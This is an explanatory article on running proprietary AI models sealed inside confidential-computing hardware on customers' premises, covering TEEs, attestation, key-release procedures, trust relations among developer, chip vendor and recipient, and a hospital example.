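# Sealed AI models on customers' hardware: who must trust the developer, the chip vendor and the recipient

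## What a sealed deployment is and how it works

A sealed deployment runs an AI model on a customer's own hardware so that the customer can use the model but cannot read its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The developer delivers the weights as an encrypted file, and the customer's machine decrypts them only inside an area of memory that the processor closes to all other software, including the operating system. The method belongs to confidential computing, the branch of computer security that protects data while a program is using it.

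Suppose a bank wants a language model to go through its loan files. The model's developer sells access over the internet, so the bank would have to send customers' records to someone else's servers. The bank refuses because it is responsible for those records and cannot check what happens to them there. The developer could give the bank a copy of the model instead, but it refuses because anyone with the weights can run the model without paying, retrain it to remove its safeguards, or pass it on. A company in the bank's position often ends up building its own model or using an open-source one, according to *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, a March 2026 post by NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI processors.

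The bank's side of this deadlock has been in the news. Haslam (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, relayed a report that large technology companies had limited their use of outside models. Two days later, Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were in public disputes over what customer data their systems had seen and kept.

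NVIDIA's design guide for self-hosted models, last updated in June 2026, compares three ways to provide a model to customers. The guide says that access over the internet protects the developer's property, open weights on the customer's machine protect the customer's data, and confidential computing protects both. The last claim is about NVIDIA's own product, and it holds only under assumptions about hardware, keys and software that the developer and the customer each have to examine.

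### The parties and what each can lose

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes three parties involved in running a model. The model owner has usually trained the model but may only have adapted it. The data owner supplies the inputs and receives the outputs. The service provider, which may be a cloud company or a computing service on the customer's premises, supplies the machines. The model owner wants to keep the weights and architecture secret from the other two, and the data owner wants the same for the inputs and outputs. The service provider wants to be able to assure both owners that it can't access the model or the data.

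The bank is two of these parties at once, because it owns the data and runs the machine. That makes it the recipient, meaning the organisation that holds the hardware, runs the model on it and feeds it records. Its main fear is that the records will leak to the developer. Its second fear, which NVIDIA attributes to anyone who hosts another company's software, is that the program may contain malicious code or try to break out of its compartment into the rest of the host.

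The developer and the recipient both depend on the processor maker, or vendor, which is not one of the white paper's three parties. The vendor (Intel, AMD or NVIDIA) designed the protected area and holds the keys that prove a chip is genuine. If the seal fails, the vendor loses the trust of customers who bought the chips for this purpose, but it loses no weights or records. A server often has chips from two vendors, since the main processor and the GPU (the chip that does most of a model's arithmetic) may come from different companies.

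### Why ordinary encryption leaves a gap

Companies routinely encrypt data at rest, so that a thief who takes a disk cannot read its files, and in transit, as it crosses a network. Neither protects data while it is being used. As Kerner explains, a prompt sits in memory as plain text while a model processes it.

The same is true of the weights, because running a model means multiplying inputs by the actual weight values, layer after layer. Homomorphic encryption allows computing on data without decrypting it, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge it too immature for the scale of present models, the largest of which have hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. So the weights have to exist in readable form somewhere in the bank's building, and on an ordinary server the administrator can read all of the memory.

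Encryption in use closes this gap with hardware. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area that the processor isolates so that other software on the machine cannot read its memory. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes the usual mechanism, an engine that encrypts data before storing them in memory and decrypts them only when the computation needs them. The processor also disables debugging tools inside the TEE, since a breakpoint or a performance counter would let an outsider follow the program as it runs. Software alone could not enforce these protections, because whoever controls the operating system could load other software to switch them off.

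Some TEEs hold a single process, while others hold a whole virtual machine, which is a complete computer simulated in software. The virtual machine, or "guest", has its own operating system and runs on a physical "host". A TEE that holds a whole virtual machine is called a confidential virtual machine (CVM). Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Existing programs can run in a CVM without a rewrite, but the protected area also includes the guest's operating system and background services, and a flaw in any of them could expose the weights.

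Protecting the main processor is not enough for a large model, because the weights must also travel to the GPU, a separate device with its own memory and debugging features. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two remedies. The first attaches an unprotected GPU to the main processor's TEE and restricts which programs can reach it. Traffic between the two chips stays unencrypted, and they warn that this approach is not completely secure. The second requires a GPU with its own TEE. The CVM decrypts the weights, re-encrypts them for the GPU and sends them across, and the GPU decrypts them inside its private memory. Cohere's *Security Model* describes a cloud service that follows the second pattern, using Intel or AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs with an authenticated, encrypted link between the chips. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* puts performance with this protection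 at 98% of an unprotected system's, though this is the vendor's own figure.

### How a distant developer can check the machine

Isolation keeps the bank from seeing inside the TEE, but it gives the developer, who is in another city, no evidence that the bank's server has a real TEE with the right program in it and isn't an ordinary machine imitating one. Two further mechanisms provide that evidence.

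The first is measurement. As the machine starts, the hardware computes a cryptographic hash, or short fingerprint, of the software it loads, from the boot code up to the serving software, which receives prompts and returns answers. Changing a single bit of the software changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly build different software to match it. A measurement therefore identifies the software exactly but doesn't describe what the software does. The developer knows what a matching hash means because it built the program, but the bank knows only that it has the same program as before, unless it has some way to examine the program itself.

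The second is attestation. The processor puts the measurement into a statement with details of the hardware and its security settings, then signs the statement with an attestation key, a secret key that the vendor has certified. The checker needs to know only the vendor's root key in advance, not each processor's key. The vendor publishes the public half of the root key and uses the secret half to sign a certificate for an intermediate key, which signs a certificate for the individual chip's key. Anyone can follow this certificate chain from the chip back to the root to confirm that the signature came from a genuine product. The GPU produces its own evidence, with a chain that leads back to its own maker.

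Attestation matters commercially because the developer can make access to the decryption key depend on it. A service called the key-release authority holds the key and releases it only to a machine whose attestation matches a list of approved hardware and software.

### From encrypted file to first answer

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* divides the process into nine short steps. At the bank they would go roughly like this:

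1. The developer builds a guest image containing an operating system, the serving software and a small attestation client. It signs the image, encrypts the weights and writes the policy that governs the release of the key.
2. The bank copies the image and the encrypted weights onto its own storage. Its staff set up the server's firmware (the low-level software built into the hardware) and host operating system, and switch the GPU into confidential mode.
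3. The bank starts the CVM from the developer's image and assigns the GPU to it. The processor measures the software as it loads.
4. A verifier working with the key-release authority sends a fresh random number. The attestation client collects evidence from the processor and the GPU and binds it to that number, so that nobody can replay a statement recorded on an earlier, honest occasion.
5. The verifier compares the evidence with the policy. Unexpected firmware, an altered image, a disabled security feature or a GPU in the wrong state leads to a refusal.
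6. If everything matches, the authority sends the key into the CVM over a secure channel, and the serving software decrypts the weights in protected memory.
7. The service begins to accept requests from the bank's network. A loan officer sends a question with a file attached, and the model's answer comes back.

The bank keeps ordinary control of the machine throughout. Its administrators can restart it, block its network connection or unplug it, and NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* says that confidential computing does not protect against any of these actions. But if the hardware works as designed, the administrators cannot read the weights.

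### What changes when the machine stands at the recipient's site

The same chips and seven steps would also work in a cloud, where the risks are different. The cloud company runs the host, but it is a third party with a reputation to protect, and a thief would have to get past its guards to attach instruments to the hardware.

Confidential computing depends on those guards more than its name suggests. According to *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025), the protection CVMs offer does not cover physical attacks or side channels (leaks through, for example, timing or memory access patterns), so current deployments rely on a trusted cloud provider to host the machines. An attestation also does not identify who operates the machine. A CVM can pass attestation in a guarded data centre or on a competitor's workbench, so a developer who cares which it is has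 to find out by other means.

In a sealed deployment, the party that must not see the weights runs the operating system, controls the network, decides when to install firmware updates and has physical possession of the hardware. It can open the case and work on it unobserved for as long as it likes. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, considers confidential computing a useful extra layer but not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks. It advises users who face such an administrator to avoid shared infrastructure run by providers they cannot trust, and to use the technology on dedicated machines. A bank worried about its cloud provider can follow this advice by buying its own servers, but the developer of a sealed model cannot, because the model has to run on the untrusted administrator's machine.

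Moving the model on site keeps the bank's records in the building and lets the bank decide which inputs go in, where the outputs go and what traffic may leave. The bank has this control because it owns the site and the network. The TEE, which on the recipient's premises mainly guards the developer's secret, adds much less to the bank's protection against the developer, because the developer's software runs inside it, where the records are in readable form. NVIDIA says its design does not cover a malicious guest image from the model provider or applications that log the data they handle.

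### Where the idea came from

The problem predates the current generation of models. *Confidential Deep Learning* (VanNostrand, Kyriazis and colleagues, 2019) looks for a way to run proprietary image-recognition models on phones without letting the phones' owners copy them. It assumes an adversary similar to the bank in the example, who controls the operating system and can read all ordinary memory and storage, and it also leaves out hardware attacks. A whole network would not fit in the protected area, which was built on a feature of ARM processors called TrustZone and gave a program about 7 MB of memory. Even a network designed for mobile devices needed 630 MB. The paper proposes splitting the network into pieces and loading them into the protected area in turn, decrypting each on arrival.

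NVIDIA removed that obstacle for large models by building a TEE into its Hopper GPUs, announced in 2022. Its Rubin chips are the third generation to have one, and NVIDIA now extends the protected area across a rack of 72 GPUs. The 2025 white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic set out how to build a complete service on such hardware, with delivery to customers' premises as one use. NVIDIA's 2026 designs are specifically for proprietary models on machines that customers run. One uses ordinary CVMs, and another places each workload in a small CVM under Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing software across many servers. According to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news item, NVIDIA added an option called Confidential Bare Metal on October 21, 2026, in which the developer manages the software on a dedicated physical server. Products have followed the designs,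 including a preview of Google's Gemini on Dell servers that NVIDIA announced in May 2026.

The assumption about who can see the source code changed between the white paper and NVIDIA's guide. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the program inside the TEE as a generic loader with no secrets of its own, and they want every party to be able to audit its source code. Under NVIDIA's design, the developer keeps exclusive control of the source code as well as the weights. The two sides agree on signed files, measurements and permitted network paths, and high-assurance customers may still ask for a source review. A bank that does not ask, or whose request the developer refuses, will be giving its loan files to a program it can identify by its fingerprint but whose source code it has not reviewed.

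## Listing who must trust whom, and for what

Before installation, a recipient can use a trust list to work out how much it will rely on a program of this kind and on everyone else involved. The list sets out what each side could lose and whose failure would cause the loss. In computer security, trusting a party means only that its failure can hurt you, however reliable it is. Failure includes mistakes and break-ins as well as dishonesty, so an honest company with one careless administrator belongs on the list.

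The list covers four assets. Two are the secrets already described, the developer's weights and the recipient's prompts and answers. The third is availability, which both sides lose if the model stops answering. The fourth, which people tend to forget, is unchanged behaviour, since the recipient tested a particular model and expects the same one next month. For each asset, the recipient asks which parties could cause its loss by failing, even if no other party fails.

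### Developer, vendor and recipient

NVIDIA's "three-way trust dilemma" involves model owners, infrastructure providers and data owners. It leaves out the chip vendor, although NVIDIA's remedy depends entirely on chips. Since the recipient usually both provides the infrastructure and owns the data, those two roles can be combined, making the three parties the developer, the recipient and the chip vendor. Each relies on the other two for something, so there are six relations to examine.

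The developer relies on the vendor for isolation that works and for attestation keys that stay secret. Checking the certificate chain back to the vendor does not reveal whether a valid signature came from an authorised key or from one that an attacker extracted from the hardware, as Pogorelec (2026) points out in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*. The developer also cannot easily inspect the vendor's work, because the proprietary parts of NVIDIA's GPU protection still hamper outside analysis, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*.

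The vendor relies on the developer for much less. It needs the developer to stop accepting firmware with known flaws, because a theft through an outdated version would also damage the chip's reputation.

The developer of a sealed model relies on the recipient not to attack the hardware, or on the hardware to withstand an attack, though in principle it need not trust the recipient at all. The RFC Editor's *RFC 9334*, a general architecture for attestation, names the customer as a possible attacker in its example of a protected machine-learning model. It also notes that physical possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible, so a checker may trust machines on its own premises and distrust machines that others own. A recipient might also try to reconstruct the model from outside, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic want the deployed model to be defended against reverse engineering as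 well as encrypted.

The recipient relies on the developer most, because the developer's program reads every record and writes every answer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that a data owner who cannot audit the program must explicitly trust the model owner. Isolation doesn't remove this need, as Ghosn, Qian and colleagues (2025) explain in *Tyche*, because it stops outsiders from reading what a program holds but doesn't stop the program from passing on what it has received. Someone must therefore trust or verify that the program behaves correctly. Ghosn and colleagues call this unrealistic if the program contains proprietary code or a full operating system, or needs frequent updates. All three may well be true of a sealed model.

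The recipient needs the vendor to provide sound evidence of which program is running, and chips without hidden functions. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker could plant malicious code at the vendor or tamper with hardware on its way to the data centre. The recipient would face the same risk with any server it bought.

The chip vendor relies on whoever holds the machine to guard it against physical attack. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, gives this as the reason confidential cloud products are in effect collaborations between chip vendors and the cloud companies that secure the hardware. In a sealed deployment, the recipient has to secure it.

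### The parties this picture hides

RFC 9334 divides attestation into roles, which helps identify the other parties. The roles include vouching for the hardware, supplying the measurements that count as good, comparing the evidence with those measurements, and acting on the result. One company may fill several roles. A recipient can ask the developer to name the company in each role, and the answers will probably include firms the recipient has never dealt with.

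The key-release authority is the most powerful of them. Under NVIDIA's *Primary Roles*, the model provider either runs the verification and key-release services itself or contracts them out. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that anyone allowed to edit the release policy can in effect decrypt the weights. They also warn against letting another party host the key service with only software controls to protect the keys, because that host could decrypt the weights if it obtained the encrypted file. A recipient already has the encrypted file, so a key service on its premises would need much stronger protection than an access policy.

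The recipient depends on the authority to keep the model running. Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* describes a scheme, the Weight Custody Manifest, in which the protected program has to renew its authorisation on schedule. If the renewal lapses, the program must stop serving and wipe its key. A billing dispute or an expired certificate at another company could therefore shut down a working model.

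The supplier of the confidential-computing software is easier to overlook. It provides the attestation client and the tools that build and measure the guest image. The client runs inside the protected area, where the key arrives, so a serious flaw in it could expose both the weights and the recipient's records.

The platform operator runs the host, installs firmware and maintains the network. It may be the recipient's own IT department, but a contractor needs a separate entry, because an honest recipient can employ one whose technician is willing to sell what the machine holds.

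### NVIDIA's list and its exclusions

NVIDIA published a list of this kind in its 2026 guide for self-hosted virtual machines. It covers seven parties:

| Party | Owns or controls | Trusted for | Not trusted with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider (the developer) | Weights, guest image, key-release policy | Defining the approved software, protecting the model | The customer's infrastructure, stored data and logs |
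| Enterprise data owner (the recipient) | Rules on data, users and retention | Deciding what data may enter and what logs may keep | Readable weights, model keys, model internals |
| Platform operator | Host, firmware updates, network, storage | Availability and a correct launch | Readable weights, model keys, decrypted memory |
| Confidential-computing software provider | Attestation client, measurement tools, GPU set-up | Correct implementation, patches, enforcement of key release | Production model keys, unless it runs the key-release service |
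| Application developer | Gateway, prompt handling, user interface | Authorisation and logging under the data owner's policy | Model keys, readable weights |
| Key-release authority | Approved measurements, release policy, key store | Correct enforcement and audit | Running the host or virtual machine, by default |
| End user | Prompts and files | Sending permitted inputs to approved applications | Model internals, administrative control |

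NVIDIA's version for Kubernetes differs in some details. It explicitly gives the model provider the serving code, and it requires trusting the platform operator to keep sensitive content out of the logs.

The table is a good starting point, but it has no row for the chip maker. NVIDIA is a party to these deployments, and a flaw in its GPU protection could expose the weights even if all seven parties behaved well. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) is more explicit about trust in chip makers. It assumes that Intel's and NVIDIA's protections work, and that Intel's online service checks the evidence correctly. It does not trust the infrastructure provider, the host's operating system or the network.

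The last column records what access each party should have to do its job, which can be much less than what its failure would expose. For example, the software provider should never see a production key, but its code runs where the key arrives.

NVIDIA's list of what the design does not stop is more useful to a buyer:

- a malicious guest image from the model provider
- vulnerable inference code inside the CVM
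- an application that logs the data it handles
- a compromised attestation or key-release administrator
- side channels
- physical attack
- denial of service, since the operator can always cut the power or the network

Other suppliers draw similar lines. Edgeless Systems' *Security overview*, for its product Contrast, leaves out application flaws, hardware attacks and denial of service.

These exclusions are hard to reconcile with the sales claims. NVIDIA writes in the same guide's conclusion that unencrypted data are "never exposed to anyone but the data owner". That can be true only if the model provider's image is trustworthy, and the first exclusion on the list is an image that isn't. Fortanix's *How can enterprises deploy proprietary AI model on premises* goes further and says that "the proof runs in both directions", so that the boundary protecting the weights also stops the provider's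 software from taking the customer's data. Attestation alone cannot prove this, because it only identifies the program. As the Agentic AI Foundation's article says, "An attested application with an approved export function still has that function." That sentence is about weights, but it applies equally to patients' records.

### Why the developer has more to trust than the recipient

NVIDIA says in its comparison of deployment methods that confidential computing protects both sides. The lists above suggest that the two sides get quite different kinds of protection.

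The developer can rely on the weights staying secret only if the vendor's keys and firmware are sound, the hardware is safe from physical attack, the serving software does not leak the weights, and the key-release authority gives the key only to approved machines.

The developer cannot get the recipient's data if the recipient's network blocks all outgoing traffic, or if the attested software does not leak the data and the chip vendor's attestation is sound. When the network is closed, a malicious program can read the data but cannot send them out.

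Suppose, for illustration, that each condition has a 95% chance of holding for the length of the contract and that failures are independent. The developer needs all four of its conditions to hold, and the chance of that is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. The recipient's data reach the developer only if the network condition fails and the software or attestation condition fails too. The chance of that is 0.05 × (1 − 0.95²), or about 0.5%, which leaves about a 99.5% chance that the data stay private. Real failures aren't independent, since a physical attack might also expose the vendor's attestation key, and nobody has reliable figures for any of these conditions. The example still shows that protection is less likely to hold when it depends on several conditions at once, and more likely to hold when there is a backup.

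The recipient also has more direct control over its own protection than the developer does. It can build its own firewall, test it and pull out the cable. The developer has to rely on other people to physically protect the machine it has supplied, and perhaps other machines too. If its policy accepts any genuine chip of the right type, an attestation key taken from such a chip anywhere in the world might unlock the weights. RFC 9334 mentions the remedy of trusting particular devices instead of everything a manufacturer vouches for.

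A closed network stops traffic, but the model's answers may still leave later by ordinary means, as when someone emails a report or sends the developer a sample of bad output. A malicious program could hide records in those answers. The sealed software may also have written encrypted files that the developer can read but the recipient can't, so a disk or server returned for service could carry records out of the building. The recipient can deal with this by keeping or destroying every disk, if it puts that in the support contract before the first disk fails.

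A model that must renew its authorisation over the internet needs an opening in the network, which a program could misuse to send data out.

### A hospital fills in the list

Suppose a hospital buys a sealed model that reads chest scans and drafts reports for its radiologists. The server has AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs, and an outside contractor maintains it in the hospital's basement. The developer writes the serving software and has hired one company to supply the attestation software and another to run the key-release service. The hospital's firewall blocks all traffic except a connection to that service, which the model uses once a day to renew its authorisation.

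The table shows how each party could cause a loss. The hospital should assume that someone will exploit any flaw, so a flaw counts as a failure even if another person has to exploit it.

| Party | Weights | Scans and reports | Availability | Unchanged behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Loses its own copy, or writes software that leaks them | Needs the key-release company's help, or a returned disk | Withdraws its approval | Supplies different weights for the same program |
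| Chip vendors | Leak an attestation key or ship flawed firmware | A flaw lets the contractor read scans in memory | Revoke a certificate, or their checking service goes down | Firmware vouches for a program that isn't running |
| Hospital | Attacks the hardware | Staff leak them, or an application logs them | Loses power or blocks the renewal link | Changes the software that prepares scans |
| Maintenance contractor | Attacks the hardware | Copies them from other servers or takes a disk | Shuts the machine down or botches an update | Restarts an old version that the policy still accepts |
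| Attestation software supplier | Its client leaks the key | A flaw lets the contractor read scans in memory | Ships a faulty update | Its tools measure the image wrongly |
| Key-release company | Gives the key to an unapproved machine | Needs the developer's help | Refuses a renewal or has an outage | Approves an altered program |

Any party could let the weights leak, which would harm the developer. Any of them could also stop the model, and attestation can't protect the hospital from that. The hospital therefore needs enough radiologists to read the scans without the model.

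The entry about different weights is worth raising with the developer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that one loading program can serve many models, so the hospital could see the same software measurement while a different model reads its scans. The Weight Custody Manifest partly addresses this by listing the approved weights alongside the approved software. The hospital can ask the developer for a similar record. It can also keep a fixed set of old scans and run them again after every update.

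The scans column depends on who runs the key-release service. While the firewall holds, the developer's program can send records only to the company that runs it. This gives the hospital some protection if that company is truly independent, but not if the developer runs the service itself, as NVIDIA's design allows. Here the developer chose the company and pays it, so the hospital has reason to ask for a say in the choice, or at least for its own contract with the company.

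## Releasing the weights only to an approved machine

The hospital's server arrives with an encrypted model on its disks, and the model will not run until the key-release company sends the decryption key. First the company has to establish that the request came from genuine chips, that they are running the developer's program, and that nobody else can read the reply. RFC 9334 names the roles in this exchange. The attester, here the CVM in the hospital's basement, supplies evidence about itself. The verifier examines that evidence, and the relying party sends or withholds the key based on the verifier's conclusion.

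An attacker can also target other roles. An endorser, usually the chip vendor, vouches that the hardware produces trustworthy evidence. A reference value provider supplies the measurements that count as good. The developer supplies them for its own image, and the chip vendors for their firmware. Tampering with these values is as dangerous as editing the release policy. The verifier owner writes the rules that the verifier applies.

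A key-release service often acts as both verifier and relying party. RFC 9334 describes two models that work when separate organisations fill these roles. In the background-check model, the machine sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier. In the passport model, the machine sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result and presents that to the relying party. The machine can reuse the signed result, so the relying party has to check that it hasn't expired.

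RFC 9334 does not define a protocol, so when a supplier says its product follows the RFC, the buyer learns little about which checks the product makes.

### The procedure and the fraud each step stops

The developer completes the first two steps before delivery. The other six happen each time the model starts, because the CVM loses its copy of the key when it shuts down.

1. The developer encrypts the weights and signs the encrypted file. Encryption makes the file useless to anyone who copies it from the hospital's disks, and the signature exposes a substituted file. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) suggests packing the weights as an encrypted container image, a standard format for distributing software.
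2. The developer fixes the approved measurements. It builds the guest image, works out the hash that the processor should report, and puts that hash in the release policy with the oldest acceptable firmware and the required security settings. Without this list, the service could not recognise altered software.
3. The CVM requests the key. The service treats everything in the request as unproven and looks up its own copy of the policy, so a caller cannot bring a more lenient one.
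4. The service sends a challenge, the fresh random number that stops replay, and accepts it only once.
5. The CVM creates a temporary pair of transport keys and keeps the private one in protected memory. It then collects a signed report from the processor, covering the measurement, the challenge and the public transport key, and a signed report from the GPU. An ordinary computer imitating a TEE cannot produce these reports.
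6. The service checks certificates, signatures, revocation and freshness. Certificates and signatures expose counterfeit chips and forged reports. Revocation lists identify keys that the vendor has withdrawn, and the firmware version in the certificate exposes outdated firmware. For freshness, the service confirms that it issued the challenge and that nobody has used it before.
7. The service compares the reported measurements with the approved ones. Altered software produces a different hash, and the service refuses.
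8. The service encrypts, or seals, the decryption key with the public transport key named in the evidence. Only the CVM that holds the private transport key can open it. This stops relay, in which one machine passes off another's evidence as its own.

Suppose the hospital's maintenance contractor attempts a relay by connecting a laptop to the key-release service, forwarding the challenge to the real server, and sending the server's evidence back. The evidence is genuine and fresh, so it passes steps 6 and 7, but the laptop receives a sealed key that it cannot open. If the laptop had substituted its own transport key, that key would not have matched the one in the signed report. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* describes a similar seal, meant to make it much harder for a hardware provider to copy an encrypted disk and start it on another machine.

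The challenge in step 4 shows that the report is recent without relying on the machine's clock. A signed timestamp could also do this, but in many TEEs the only clock is outside the protected area, where the recipient can change it. With a challenge, the service can use its own clock, because it knows the hardware signed the report after the service generated the number. The measurement in the report may still date from when the machine started, possibly weeks earlier, and the machine's state can change right after the check. The service can repeat the check at intervals, which requires regular contact with the machine.

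The firmware check in step 6 depends on how the vendor makes its signing keys. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper on a cloud service that runs AI models on users' messages, explains AMD's method. Each processor combines a unique secret with its firmware's version numbers to produce the key that signs its reports, so updating the firmware changes the key. AMD's certificate for that key states the firmware version, so the verifier doesn't have to trust the firmware to report its own version correctly.

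These steps tie the release to the hospital's own server only if the policy also lists the identities of that server's chips. Someone must then update the list whenever an engineer replaces a processor, and the list doesn't protect against a key extracted from a listed chip.

### Tying the processor and the GPU to one machine

A GPU produces its evidence much as a processor does. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), an NVIDIA GPU derives an attestation key at boot from measurements of its own hardware. It signs the public half of that key with an identity key built into the device, and certificates connect the identity key to NVIDIA. The GPU puts each challenge it receives in a report and signs the report with the attestation key. A valid report shows that a genuine NVIDIA GPU is running in confidential mode.

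The service needs the GPU's report as well as the processor's. The processor's report covers the guest software but not the state of the GPU, so a service that relied on it alone might release the key to a server with GPU protection turned off. The GPU's report does not identify the program that will use the GPU. *C8s* (2026), a design for confidential Kubernetes, therefore treats the processor as the anchor and verifies the GPU's evidence alongside the processor's measurement. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the same pairing on newer chips, where the GPU releases the keys for its encrypted session only after the chain of evidence has been validated.

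Checking both reports separately does not prevent fraud. The contractor could combine a good processor report from the hospital's server with a good GPU report from another machine. Putting the same challenge in both reports would not prevent this, because the contractor could forward it to both machines.

RFC 9334 calls this kind of machine a composite device. One component, the lead attester, collects evidence from the others and sends the combined set to the verifier. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* does this by putting the GPU's report in the user-data field of Intel's signed report, which the guest software can fill in before the processor signs. Replacing the GPU report afterwards would invalidate Intel's signature.

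However, the processor will sign whatever the guest puts in that field, so the link between the two chips is sound only if the guest software took the report from the GPU at the other end of its own encrypted connection. The key-release service also checks the software's measurement, so it can rely on the software to do this, provided the developer wrote that part correctly.

Meta moves the GPU check into the CVM. The guest software examines the GPU's evidence at boot and shuts the virtual machine down if anything is wrong. An outside party can then rely on the processor's report, because the measurement in it covers the software that checks the GPU. Meta gets the correct GPU measurements from NVIDIA in advance, and the host passes them to the guest. The guest accepts only firmware versions that Meta has written into the guest's code.

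This would be less convenient in a sealed deployment. The recipient controls the host, so the guest would have to confirm that the reference measurements came from NVIDIA. A new GPU firmware version would also require a new guest image, and the developer would have to approve the image's measurement before the hospital could install the update.

Whichever design the developer chooses, the check has to include every GPU in the server. A large model is often split across several GPUs, and any unprotected GPU would receive its share of the weights in readable form.

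### The Weight Custody Manifest as a worked example

OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, published the Weight Custody Manifest in September 2026 as an open specification with a Python toolkit and a set of tests. It is still a developer preview. The manifest lists the approved weights and software, and the hardware evidence that the key-release service must require. Both the model's builder and the custodian, who runs the service, sign the manifest. An optional connection to OpenSSF Model Signing, a separate scheme for signing model files, links the listed weights to a record of where they came from.

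In the hospital example, the developer would be the builder and the key-release company would be the custodian. The hospital would not sign anything, but it could read the manifest to see which software the other two had approved. Leaving the hospital out of the signing fits the scheme's purpose. Pogorelec quotes Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, as saying that "WCM protects the model from the customer."

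The exchange follows steps 3 to 8 above. The service also pins the manifest, meaning it stores the identity of the manifest it will accept. This matters because anyone can write a manifest and sign it with their own keys. The signatures would be valid but would not show that the developer had agreed to the manifest.

Siddique ran the public example for an article published by the Agentic AI Foundation. The program creates a manifest, signs it with the builder's and custodian's keys, checks both signatures and pins the result. It then makes two requests, each with a fresh challenge. The first presents the approved measurement and receives the key. The second presents a different measurement, representing a modified serving program, and the service refuses because that measurement is not on the accepted list. The manifest is the same for both requests, so the different outcomes come from the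 comparison in step 7.

The key in this example is a placeholder, and there is no confidential hardware or actual model. OPAQUE's other tests go further, but in different directions:

| Test | What ran | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public example | Service and workload in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence | The service accepts a listed measurement and refuses an unlisted one | Whether any hardware protects the key or the weights |
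| Conformance suite | 91 cases using synthetic certificates | The reference code follows the protocol's rules | Real certificates, and any cryptographic check of GPU evidence |
| OPAQUE's hardware runs | The exchange on an NVIDIA H100, and on separate AMD and Intel servers | The exchange can work with real chips | How it fares on a server whose owner wants the weights |

The suite has 91 cases in four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10. Its subjects include manifest signatures, release decisions, custody while the model runs, and the ancestry of derived models. All the cases pass, but Siddique describes this as a self-test of the reference code, not independent certification. The missing GPU check is the largest gap for a big model, because its weights are on the GPU while it runs.

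The hardware runs are better evidence that the scheme can work in practice, since real chips had to produce the reports. But the AMD and Intel servers were in Azure's and Google's clouds, where the cloud company guards the machine. OPAQUE also reports that two independent builds of the toolkit produced identical output across 5,948 files. Repeatable builds help an outsider confirm that the toolkit matches its published source code, but they provide no evidence about the chips.

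Pogorelec concludes that to confirm the hardware, builders need a separate test on the machine they plan to deploy. At the hospital, the developer could repeat the changed-measurement test on the real server before sending the real key. It would start a slightly altered image and check that the service refuses it, then check that the service also refuses the approved image when the GPU's confidential mode is off.

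### Who should operate the key-release service

The developer, the recipient or an outside custodian must keep this service running. The choice depends partly on who should respond when the hospital's server fails to start at night.

A developer that runs the service itself can quickly withdraw approval if its engineers find a flaw in the serving software, without waiting for another company. It also never has to give anyone else a copy of the key to store. But it must keep the service available day and night for every customer, and it receives evidence from each customer's machine. RFC 9334 warns that such evidence can reveal a great deal about a device's internal state, including weak firmware that an attacker could target. The hospital should ask how long the developer keeps these records and who can see them.

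Running the key service at the recipient's site lets the model restart without an internet connection, which a ship or a military base may need. The recipient already holds the encrypted weights, so the service needs its own TEE to stop the recipient from reading the key. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a suitable design, in which the developer sends the key and policy to a key service running in its own CVM, while the customer's ordinary storage holds the encrypted weights.

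In this design, the developer must also verify the key service's own CVM before giving it the key. RFC 9334 allows for such a check when a relying party wants proof that a verifier is sound. The key service then checks the model's server in the same way. If both run on the same type of chip, a flaw that exposes one may well expose the other.

An on-site service can also use outdated information, because the recipient controls the service's network and storage. The recipient could block news of a revoked certificate or restore a backup containing last year's policy. The developer can give each policy an expiry date, but that only works if the recipient can't set the clock back. AMD's processors have a protected counter of elapsed time, which Meta combines with an authenticated time signal from the network when a CVM boots. A site with no outside connection would need another trustworthy source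 for the starting time.

An outside custodian can staff the service around the clock for many developers at once. Under a jointly signed policy such as the Weight Custody Manifest, both the custodian and the developer must sign each new version of the software. That offers some protection against a careless or dishonest employee at either company, but it can delay an urgent security fix. The contract should specify how quickly the custodian must sign, who is on call at weekends, and who gets the keys if the custodian goes out of business. It could also let the recipient share authority over release.

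A remote service is simpler for a hospital with a good internet connection, whether the developer or a custodian runs it. An on-site service is a second protected system that the developer has to check and patch on hardware it doesn't control. It is probably worthwhile only where the model has to start without a connection.

### Common errors and how they show

Meta's WhatsApp service is a useful case because outside auditors examined it in detail. It runs on AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Users' phones are the relying parties, and each phone withholds its messages until attestation succeeds, just as a key-release service withholds the key. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), a pre-launch security review, lists 28 issues, eight of high severity. Meta fixed 16 completely and four partly before launch, and chose not to fix the other eight, which were minor.

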